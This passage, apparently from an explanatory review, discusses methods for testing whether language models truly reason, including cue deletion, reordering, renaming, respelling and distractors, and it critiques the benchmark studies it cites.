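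Some of the 21 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Gemini scored zero on one of the original puzzles, so its score there could not have fallen. Each model attempted each version only once, so a gain of an answer or two may be chance.

The score can also overstate the damage, as in the Pali puzzle. Two of its questions need *hoti*, and one of them is to translate "rājo gāmassa devo hoti". The puzzle separately supplies the words for king, god and village, so a good solver could guess that the sentence means "The king is the god of the village", learn *hoti* from it, and use the word in the other question. Gemini scored 0.88 on this puzzle both with and without the deleted example.

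The score also counts only whole words. *Samano* ("philosopher") appears only in the deleted Pali example, but a solver could rebuild it from *samane* ("philosophers") and the ending *-o* on other singular subjects. A designer who uses this method should closely examine any deletion with a high score and try to solve the shortened puzzle before calling it unsolvable.

Deleting an apparently harmless example sometimes lowered the score as well. On the puzzle about Ulwa, Gemini's score fell from 1.00 to 0.60 after a deletion it had classified as harmless. The model could have relied on redundancy, but that classification may also have been wrong, since this deletion was chosen to lower the score the most.

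### Deleting the evidence and leaving the cues

In their October 2026 study of CLadder, Clarke and colleagues ran a cue-reduction test in reverse, removing evidence and leaving the cues. A model that depended on the evidence should have failed.

A CLadder question describes which things affect which, gives probabilities, and then asks, for example, whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery. The causal description matters because a difference in recovery rates may come from a third factor, such as age, that affects both treatment and recovery. When Clarke and colleagues removed this description and the background conditions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the probabilities lowered accuracy more, but as described earlier, the models still scored well above chance.

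Clarke and colleagues also found cues that could explain this. In many questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities is almost enough to answer correctly, even when the question supplies seven. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contains the word "increase". The classifier answered 87 percent of questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84 percent without step-by-step reasoning and 94 percent with it.

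This shows that a model could score well without causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that the language models used the same cues as the classifier. Results on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with similar wording, suggest that they did not use quite the same ones. The classifier scored 79 percent there without further training, while the frontier models scored between 49 and 52 percent, which is no better than guessing.

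The reverse test also has a weakness, because a good reasoner could score somewhat above 50 percent on the damaged questions. The models had to answer yes or no, and a sensible reasoner without the causal description might assume that no third factor is involved and often be right. If the description implies that one thing cannot affect another, the answer is no whatever the probabilities are. A fairer version would let the model answer that the information is insufficient, and would leave out questions that a solver can still answer with the remaining information.

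Clarke and colleagues also deleted single words and word fragments from questions and ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each version. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100 percent to about zero. The word has no bearing on the calculation, so this drop is better evidence that the model depends on surface wording than a high score on a damaged question is.

### Texts that are less explicit to begin with

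A researcher can also compare existing texts that differ in how much they spell out. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* does this with ReCITE, a benchmark made from 292 published papers. Each paper contains a diagram of causes and effects, and the model has to rebuild the diagram from the text alone. The researchers define a text's explicitness as a proportion:

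explicitness = events in the diagram that the text names or implies / all events in the diagram

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged an F1 of 0.535 across all texts in the version of the study that tested models from late 2025.

As mentioned earlier, scores halved on the least explicit texts, but those texts differ in other ways too. Longer papers tended to be more explicit, and a paper that leaves out half the events in its own diagram may also explain the rest badly. Editing a single paper would give stronger evidence. To isolate the effect of explicitness, a designer could take a paper that mentions an event five times, delete four of the mentions, and compare scores on the two versions.

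The researchers made one direct change by giving the models the names of all the events. Opus then scored 0.551, compared with 0.535 earlier, and the researchers concluded that finding the events was not the main difficulty. But the 0.535 gives partial credit and covers both the events and the links between them. On a stricter count of links alone, Opus had scored 0.297 without the names, so supplying them may have helped far more than the researchers suggest.

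*UNVEILING* (2025) similarly compares language puzzles. Most models did worse when a puzzle had more grammatical features for which the examples gave exactly enough evidence, and better when it had more examples than needed. This fits the idea that redundancy helps models, but puzzles with few extra examples may be harder for other reasons.

### Grading clues by how much they settle

A designer can make a puzzle harder without deleting clues by choosing clues that each rule out fewer solutions. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, do this in part of Mystery-Zebra, a benchmark of logic puzzles like those in ZebraLogic. The benchmark includes 4,250 newly generated puzzles in 12 levels. In principle, the more solutions a clue would leave open on its own, the higher its level. For example, "Ida lives directly to the left of Raj" is a level 1 clue, and "Ida lives somewhere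 to the left of Raj" is a level 5 clue.

One can check this by counting. Five people can live in five houses in 120 different orders, and each clue is consistent with some of them.

| Level | Clue | Orders left open, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ida lives directly to the left of Raj | 24 |
| 2 | Ida lives directly between Raj and Tom | 12 |
| 4 | Ida lives in an odd-numbered house | 72 |
| 5 | Ida lives somewhere to the left of Raj | 60 |
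| 7 | Ida lives somewhere between Raj and Tom | 40 |

The levels follow the principle only loosely. The level 2 clue settles more than the level 1 clue, and the level 7 clue settles more than those at levels 4 and 5. Also, a puzzle needs only one clue from its own level, and the rest can come from lower levels.

Beyer and Reed tested six open models released before 2025, scoring each by the share of the solution grid it filled in correctly. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.57 at level 1 and 0.31 at level 12. Across all models, however, accuracy correlated less strongly with level (−0.17) than with the number of positions in each row of the grid (−0.70).

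Scores dipped at levels 2 and 7. Grid size is a simpler explanation than the "between" clues that Beyer and Reed suggest may be the reason. A "between" clue needs at least three positions, so these levels have none of the easy two-position grids. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 0.51 averaged over all grid sizes. Without the two-position grids, its average is about 0.43, the same as its score at levels 2 and 7. Levels 10 to 12 also lack the smallest grids, so part of the fall in scores there comes from grid size.

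*MultiZebraLogic* (2025) likewise found that the types of clue that were hard for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, followed no consistent pattern across puzzle sizes. To test whether weaker clues are harder, a designer should compare them in puzzles of the same size. Even then, the puzzles are not matched versions, because replacing "directly to the left" with "somewhere to the left" changes the evidence needed to solve the puzzle, which may then need another clue to have only one solution.

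## Cues that remain: event order, familiar names and answer patterns

A designer can delete every "so" and every repeated clue from a story and still leave other cues that make the answer easy to guess, each of which needs a different edit. In the cue-reduced fern story, the watering comes just before the death, which hints at the cause. Most readers know that weed killer kills plants, so the words "weed killer" and "fern" almost give the answer by themselves. And if the correct answer to most questions in a test is the first event in the story, a model can score well by always choosing the first event.

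### Telling the effect first

Stories often mention causes before effects, so a model can guess that the earlier event caused the later one. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by telling chains of events forwards and backwards. The researchers had language models invent events, joined them at random into chains of 4 to 20, and had a model write one sentence for each link. In the backward stories, the last link came first, and each sentence gave the effect before the cause. For example, if an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, the backward story opens with the fundraiser.

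This produced about 2,500 stories. Graduate students who had not seen the intended chains reconstructed them from a sample of 150 stories, and over 98 percent of their reconstructions were correct. The text was therefore enough to determine the order of the events in both directions.

The models then answered yes/no questions about whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, did very well on forward stories and much worse on backward ones, especially long ones. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples hardly helped GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking, from 2025, closed the gap between the two directions.

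All of these stories kept their causal wording, so the older models made mistakes even when the text stated every causal link. They would probably rely even more on event order in a text without words like "because".

Yamin and colleagues also had models list all the events in causal order, then worked out the answers from the list alone. With this method, GPT-4o did about 50 percent better on backward stories than when it answered directly, and as well as it did on forward ones. The improvement disappeared when the model received both the list and the story. They suspect that making the list forces a model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again lets it return to guessing from the order in which events are told.

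The format may also have helped. A list implies that the events form a single chain, so one of any two events must cause the other. A model answering yes/no questions can instead say no in both directions. Ding and Zhang saw a similar difference when Qwen2.5-7B chose between two causal directions instead of answering yes or no. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompt with both the list and the story included a statement that each event causes all the later ones.

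In a second experiment, which used chains of 3 to 9 events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web, GPT-4o again did worse on backward stories. This evidence is weaker because the forward and backward stories differ in more than the order of events. One backward story about a bankruptcy describes the same "sting of rejection" three times, and stories assembled from real web sentences can use different sentences in each direction.

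To keep the order of events from revealing the answer, a designer can put the effect first in half of the items. In a text without causal words, swapping the sentences would make the effect seem to happen first, so the designer has to state the times: "The fern died on Tuesday. On Monday, Mara had watered it from a can that had held weed killer." The reader still knows that the watering came first, but a model can no longer find the cause by choosing the first event mentioned.

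### Giving facts in the order of use

The order in which a problem gives its facts can also reveal how to solve it. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) took maths problems that give their facts in a different order from the solution. They had GPT-4o list the facts in the solution's order, then rewrite each problem with the facts in that order or its reverse.

Putting the facts in the order they are used raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reversing that order usually lowered accuracy by a smaller amount, but raised it slightly in two cases. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4o's rewriting rather than the order, so it is fairer to compare the two rewritten versions with each other than with the original. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the order of use made it more likely that at least one of several attempts was right,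 but barely changed how often most attempts were right.

Zhou and colleagues think models tend to discuss facts in the order they read them. They gave 12 models meaningless problems full of invented words and measured how far each model departed from the original order of those words. Models that departed further generally ranked higher in coding and maths, but the relationship is loose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly the same score, 0.56 and 0.54, but ranked 21st and 123rd in coding.

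*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It finds that models look up a stated fact partly by its position among the other facts, such as second or third. The pattern is clearest in Qwen models and weaker in Gemma and Llama.

Order alone may matter less for newer models. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues found drops of over 30 percent when premises were out of order. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting them, for instance by turning "Ana is in front of Ben" into "Ben is behind Ana", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures don't directly measure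 progress. A designer can still shuffle the evidence with little effort, provided the story's timeline stays clear.

### Stories that contradict common sense

A model may also ignore the story and answer based on what usually happens. To test this, Yamin and colleagues wrote stories with unusual causes. In one, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which improves her thinking. The story implies that the job made her happier, although stressful jobs usually make people less happy.

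They ran a similar test on the CauseNet chains. They asked GPT-4o which causal links it considered atypical, such as streambank erosion causing higher prices, and compared its accuracy on those links and on ordinary ones. All the stories told events in the order they happened, so event order could not affect the comparison.

| Story and method | Links that fit general knowledge | Links that conflict with it |
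|---|---|---|
| Sentences by GPT-4o, direct answer | 99.8 | 67.2 |
| Sentences by GPT-4o, answer from list | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, direct answer | 90.9 | 52.1 |
| Web sentences, answer from list | 97.9 | 93.2 |

*Percentage of correct answers by GPT-4o.*

Step-by-step reasoning raised the two low scores only to 73.1 and 57.6 percent. However, the gap probably overstates how much GPT-4o relied on general knowledge. Streambank erosion leads to higher prices only through other events, and links like this may be harder to follow as well as less familiar. "No" can also be a reasonable answer in stories assembled from web sentences, because if one website states that A can cause B and another that B can cause C, A doesn't necessarily cause C. The human check doesn't settle this, because the students rebuilt whole chains and did not answer questions about distant pairs.

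### Replacing familiar names

A designer can also make general knowledge useless, without contradicting it, by replacing familiar names. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the meaningful names in CLadder questions with symbols, so "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, but kept the numbers and causal words the same. They tested 14 open models, from 3.8 billion to about a trillion parameters, and scored their immediate answers, without step-by-step reasoning.

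On questions about the effect of changing something, average accuracy fell from 61.8 to 54.2 percent for the five smaller models and from 64.2 to 57.5 percent for the nine larger ones. Yu and Zhou also replaced every noun in two multiple-choice benchmarks about everyday causes, CRASS and e-CARE. The larger models' accuracy fell from 91.6 to 62.0 percent on CRASS and from 81.1 to 63.0 percent on e-CARE. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark that remained after excluding two in which the model gave the same answer to every question.

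Scores fall most on CRASS and e-CARE, but these falls are the least informative about cue reliance. For example, a question might be what would have happened if a man had dropped a pillow instead of a glass. Nobody could answer it once symbols replaced both nouns. The nouns are essential evidence, like the word "because" in the sentences about wugs.

CLadder is a better test because its questions supply the probabilities. Renaming lowered accuracy most in stories with strong real-world associations, by 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but raised it by 8.8 points in stories about water. This suggests the models had been using general knowledge. On CLadder questions that already used invented words, renaming made almost no difference. Yu and Zhou describe this difference as 17 times smaller in their abstract and 19 times smaller in the main text, but a ratio means little when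 one of the differences is close to zero. The models were also near chance on these questions, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

Some renamed questions are faulty. In one published example, the outcome is X3 in the text but X2 in the question. In another, the renaming changed "drink coffee" to "X2 coffee" in the question but not in the text. A reader could probably guess the meaning of the second question but not the first. A designer should replace each name with an invented noun everywhere it appears, then have someone solve the renamed question.

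The effect also depends on how the models answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs were unusable. With five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2 percent of the renamed questions right, more than the 64.0 percent it had scored on the originals without examples. It could evidently answer many questions without familiar names. (It may have learned from the examples to compare the first two probabilities, the cue that Clarke and colleagues found in CLadder.)

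### Respelling a language

Renaming is harder in language puzzles because the solver has to find patterns inside words. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) respelled 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad so that models could not use prior knowledge of the languages.

For each puzzle, experts wrote rules about which letters could be swapped. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. A respelling can swap the pair *e* and *i* with the pair *o* and *u*, but separating *e* from *i* would hide the pattern. The experts also left unchanged people's names and any words that might help a solver because they resemble English. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved each one.

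The benchmark has 6,995 questions, counting the original puzzles and up to six respellings of each. The best scores among 15 models fell from about 0.59 on the originals to 0.48 on the respelled puzzles.

People also find strange spellings harder. Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people an original or a respelled version of one of six easier puzzles, and those with the respelled version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same six puzzles, the reasoning models lost 5.8 points and all models lost 8.6. The strange spelling alone could explain the reasoning models' entire loss on these puzzles. Without the human comparison, a benchmark designer might mistake that loss for reliance on prior knowledge.

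Other results point to prior knowledge. Respelling lowered scores by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles, and the loss on the harder puzzles was generally larger for widely spoken languages. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8 percent of the original questions but only 2 percent of the respelled ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Scores fell by a similar amount on five puzzles that had not yet appeared online, so memorised answers cannot explain the whole effect.

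### Words that predict the answer

A cue can also lie in the test as a whole. If most questions containing the word "not" have the answer "no", a model can use that pattern without understanding any of them. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such patterns in 19 benchmarks. They trained simple classifiers on features such as counts of words and word pairs, and measured how well these predicted the correct answers to new questions with Cohen's kappa:

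κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On a yes/no test where guessing gets half the answers right, a kappa of 0.6 means 80 percent accuracy. The classifiers scored above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying.

As with CLadder, language models may not use the patterns a classifier finds, because the classifiers were trained on questions from the same benchmark and a language model may never have seen that benchmark. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore checked whether language models did better on the questions the classifiers got right. They found moderate evidence of this for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer, all from 2024 or earlier. They call the evidence inconclusive because those questions might just be easier.

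A designer can remove such a pattern by writing similar questions with opposite answers. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) does this with groups of three events. In one pair, the first question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second asks whether the monsoon will cause both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test. Other groups of events reverse the answers, so the form of the question does not reveal the answer either.

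Wang and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures. Without further training, it scored 52.9, 61.2 and 62.9 percent. Training on the answers alone hardly changed these scores (52.4, 63.9 and 65.5 percent). Training on written reasoning as well raised them to 89.2, 69.0 and 85.6 percent. Gradually removing the reasoning from the text the model was trained to write gave similar or better results.

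They attribute the low scores to the model matching questions by their wording. But a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would have got almost every test question wrong, and this model stayed above 50 percent. It seems to have learned very little from the answers. The written reasoning also consisted of set phrases for each causal structure, so the better scores may come partly from learning which phrase fits which question.

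### Easy versions of famous puzzles

A model may also recognise a particular question and recall its answer. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by making 97 famous puzzles trivially easy. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? With these numbers, they can't. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a different yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

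The edit changes both the evidence and the answer, so the versions are not matched. A model that fails the easy version may have recalled the famous one, or it may be bad at such problems in general. To separate these explanations, the researchers reworded 64 of the easy puzzles, for example by changing the chameleons to football fans who switch teams.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
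|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

*Percentage of correct answers on the 64 puzzles that have all three versions.*

All nine models in this comparison did better on the reworded puzzles than on the easy versions that resembled famous puzzles, so they could solve some problems that they failed in the familiar wording. The difference for o3 was only about three puzzles, and o3 did no worse on the easy versions than on the famous puzzles. On the full set of 97, however, it scored 87.6 percent on the famous puzzles and 74.2 percent on the easy versions.

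Malek and colleagues also read o1's solutions. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer and almost exactly the solution to the famous version. It could also reach a correct answer by reusing a famous solution. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 adapted the famous proof, found that it no longer ruled anything out, and answered yes without showing how the chameleons should meet.

### When a reader is supposed to use world knowledge

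One could object that using world knowledge is part of reasoning. Explaining why the fern died requires knowing what weed killer does. Answering "no" when asked whether a stressful job made someone happier may also be a reasonable response to an implausible story.

This is a fair criticism of the first common-sense test by Yamin and colleagues, which told models to use the story "as context" and then asked whether one event caused another. It applies less to their CauseNet test, which asked for the answer "according to the hypothetical narrative". Their first test of event order avoided the problem by joining unrelated events at random, so world knowledge was little help either way.

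*LINGOLY-TOO* avoids this objection too, because its puzzles are self-contained and respelling doesn't affect general knowledge or English. Renaming the variables in CLadder is also fair if the renamed questions are sound, because the answer should come from the information supplied. Removing the nouns from CRASS and e-CARE is unfair, because those benchmarks test everyday knowledge. *CausalFlip* prevents models from relying on answer patterns but still requires world knowledge, because its questions don't include facts such as what monsoons do. The easy puzzles avoid the objection because remembering a different puzzle doesn't help solve the one in the text, and the reworded versions show whether a model has the knowledge it needs.

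Answering a question about an ordinary story like Mara's requires world knowledge, so a test designer cannot eliminate the influence of that knowledge but can measure it. The designer can ask separately whether weed killer can kill a fern, to check whether the model knows the necessary fact. The designer can also ask why the fern died without supplying the story, to see how often the model guesses the answer.

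## Adding irrelevant facts: what counts and how much the number matters

A designer could add distractors to this problem:

*Nadia bakes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon. She packs them into bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?*

Nadia has 42 rolls, so she fills 7 bags.

### What an added fact must not change

An added fact is a distractor only if it leaves the correct answer and the evidence needed to reach it unchanged, and doesn't add support for another answer. "She eats 6 rolls before packing" isn't a distractor because it changes the answer to 6 bags. "Twelve of the afternoon rolls are burnt" is harder to judge. There is no mention of Nadia throwing them away, but many people would, and a solver who leaves them out gets 5 bags. "She bakes 40 rolls that day" isn't a distractor either, because it contradicts the two numbers the solver needs.

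Published items can come close to breaking these conditions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked how much more 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, since giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Two reasoning models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, left out the donated food and answered $39. They were wrong, but the word "if" makes the donation part of the question, so a reader could reasonably assume that it matters.

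An item in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has a different problem in that its distractor implies a father was 14 when his daughter was born. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The distractor is that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica was 4 then and the father 12, and Claire was born two years later. The answer is still 24, but a solver who works out the father's age may start to doubt the other ages.

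### From off-topic to tempting

Distractors also differ in how closely they resemble the facts a solver needs. Each sentence below could go just before the question about Nadia's bags, and the answer would still be 7.

| Grade | Added sentence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Her neighbour is learning the violin. | None |
| On-topic, no number | Some of the afternoon rolls have seeds on top. | Treating the seeded rolls as separate, though the text doesn't say how many there are |
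| On-topic, usable number | Twelve of the afternoon rolls have seeds on top. | Subtracting 12 and answering 5 |

The number 12 is tempting partly because wrongly subtracting it gives a neat result: 42 − 12 = 30, which fills exactly 5 bags. With 11 seeded rolls, the solver would have one roll left over and might notice the mistake. Off-topic sentences can also contain numbers, such as the price of the violin, so a designer who wants to know whether the topic or the number causes the errors should change one at a time.

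### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues built the GSM-IC test by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They used templates to vary the sentence's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. In a problem about fairground tickets, the sentence might give somebody's shoe size or how far a neighbour rides to the bus station. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the solution.

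Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 95 percent of the original problems with step-by-step reasoning and 72.4 percent of those with an irrelevant sentence added. It scored 80.7 percent when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1 percent when it was on-topic. Mentioning someone connected to a character in the problem lowered accuracy from 76.6 to 68.3 percent, while the size of the added number had less effect. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score to 77.8 percent, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1 percent.

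The starting score of 95 percent is probably too high for a fair comparison, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of those successes may have been lucky, and any rewording could have turned them into failures.

They also report that Codex consistently solved only 6 of the 100 problems, getting them right whichever sentence they added. This figure exaggerates how often Codex failed, because a problem counted only if Codex solved all of its roughly 40 versions in their sample. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13 percent of the time.

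### Facts that look useful

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote more tempting distractors, which they called "NoOp" because the added facts require no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

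| Model | Without the distractor | With the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

*Percentage of correct answers in the tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues.*

The researchers also put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and no distractor. This helped some models but not others.

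The experiment had no neutral sentences for comparison, so it couldn't show how much of the fall came from the tempting content. Qu and Gomes (2026) added this comparison in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The original NoOp items were never released, so they made new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distractors for each problem template, a person chose one, and the researchers checked a random sample of the finished problems by hand. They then wrote neutral sentences of similar length, some with the same numbers as the distractors and some with none.

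| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, same number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Tempting distractor | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Fact that requires another calculation | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

*Fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with step-by-step reasoning.*

Neutral text without numbers barely lowered scores. A number in a neutral sentence lowered them somewhat, and the same number in a tempting sentence lowered them three to seven times as much. The tempting distractor even lowered scores more than a fact that made the problem longer to solve. All three models tested date from 2024, so newer ones may be less affected.

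Qu and Gomes also looked for the source of the error inside Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They took problems that the model failed only with the tempting distractor, and replaced its internal representation of the question with the one from the neutral version. Doing this at any layer up to the 22nd fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it made almost no difference. Their other experiments suggest that the model determines which operations to perform between these two layers, so the distractor seems to disrupt that step rather than the arithmetic. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that carry information between words) in this range corrected 51 percent of the failures. Doubling a similar number of random heads elsewhere corrected 19 percent, so some of the failures were easy to correct.

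Tests in other settings also suggest that closeness matters. *DAGGER* (2026) compares three kinds of distractor in Bengali maths problems. Quantities belonging to a related person or thing led to the highest error rates, 46 to 94 percent across groups of models. The ranges for irrelevant attributes (24 to 81 percent) and for events with no effect (27 to 86 percent) overlap with that range, so the type of distractor is only part of the explanation. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while one small standard model, Qwen 2.5 3B, lost 40.7. The reasoning models also wrote about five times as much text per problem.

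More reasoning does not always help a model ignore irrelevant material. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematical statements or computer code. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the questions correctly with little reasoning, but as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90 percent with the mathematical statements and about 80 percent with the code. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning, no matter how many pieces of code surrounded the question.

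*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines similar questions, in which a text about a cat and a dog might also give the probability that they weigh certain amounts. Models gave far more attention to the distractors when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier word when computing the next one. This result does not show that the attention caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong may then attend to the distractors more often.

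### How GSM-DC adds many distractors safely

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the number of irrelevant facts using GSM-DC, their 2025 benchmark of problems built from networks of quantities. A program generates each problem in three stages.

1. It draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. The graph has no loops, so the program can put the quantities in an order where each comes after the ones it depends on. It then fixes the solution path, which is the chain of quantities needed for the answer.
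2. It attaches distractor nodes off the path. Arrows can run from the path to a distractor but not back.
3. It turns every node and its arrows into a sentence using templates, and shuffles the distractors among the sentences that matter.

In a published example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The solution is 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16. (GSM-DC gives the answer as 1, because it keeps only the remainder after division by 5.)

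One distractor in this example is that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities on the solution path. It is on-topic, but the solver never needs it.

GSM-DC scores each solution in three ways, with no partial credit:

- **Step accuracy** requires every equation to be correct, every step to use only quantities that the model has already defined, and the solution to follow the right path.
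- **Path accuracy** requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no unnecessary ones, but allows mistakes in arithmetic.
- **Answer accuracy** requires only the final answer to be correct.

A model therefore passes on answer accuracy but fails on the other two measures if it calculates the number of seafood supermarkets, ignores the result and gives the right answer. Low step accuracy can reflect harmless extra work as well as wrong answers. Answer accuracy can make a model look better than it is, because a random guess among the five possible answers is right one time in five.

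### More distractors, more errors

Yang and colleagues gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors and solution paths of 2 to 5 steps, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt included five solved examples and a description of how the quantities in the problem were related. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent.

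The low scores with a single distractor are probably due partly to the unusual arithmetic. In one published solution, GPT-4o-mini followed the right path but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the remainder rule makes it 4. The change in score between 1 and 15 distractors is therefore a better measure of the distractors' effect than either score alone, though extra distractors also lengthen the text.

The researchers summarise the results with a formula for the error rate *E*, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ depends on the number of steps:

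E ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the reported exponent δ is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would therefore multiply the error rate by about 1.08 on two-step problems and 1.40 on five-step problems.

However, the exponent for five steps does not fit the scores. Grok's error rate rose from 57 to 81 percent between 1 and 15 distractors, but the formula gives 57 × 15^0.49, or about 215 percent. An exponent of about 0.13 would fit those two points. Yang and colleagues' graphs are better evidence than the exponents for their finding that distractors do more harm in longer problems.

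### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training could help. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps with no distractors, few ("light"), more ("medium"), many ("hard") or a mixture. They then tested each version on problems of up to 22 steps.

| Training | Up to 15 steps, distractors | Over 15 steps, distractors | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Over 15 steps, no distractors |
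|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

*Step accuracy, in percent.*

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained them, and did not lower accuracy on problems without them. Training with fewer distractors also helped at familiar lengths, but the model then did worse on longer problems than a model trained without distractors. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. But they defined difficulty by the number of distractors in a problem, not by how tempting each one is, so the experiment cannot show whether tempting distractors make better training material.

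Accuracy rose a little more when the model could try several next steps at each point in a solution. A second model, trained to recognise mistakes in partial solutions, chose which attempts to continue. On the longer problems, this raised the step accuracy of the model trained with many distractors from 18.6 to 24.2 percent. All the training used one small model, so larger ones may respond differently.

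### Red herrings in logic puzzles

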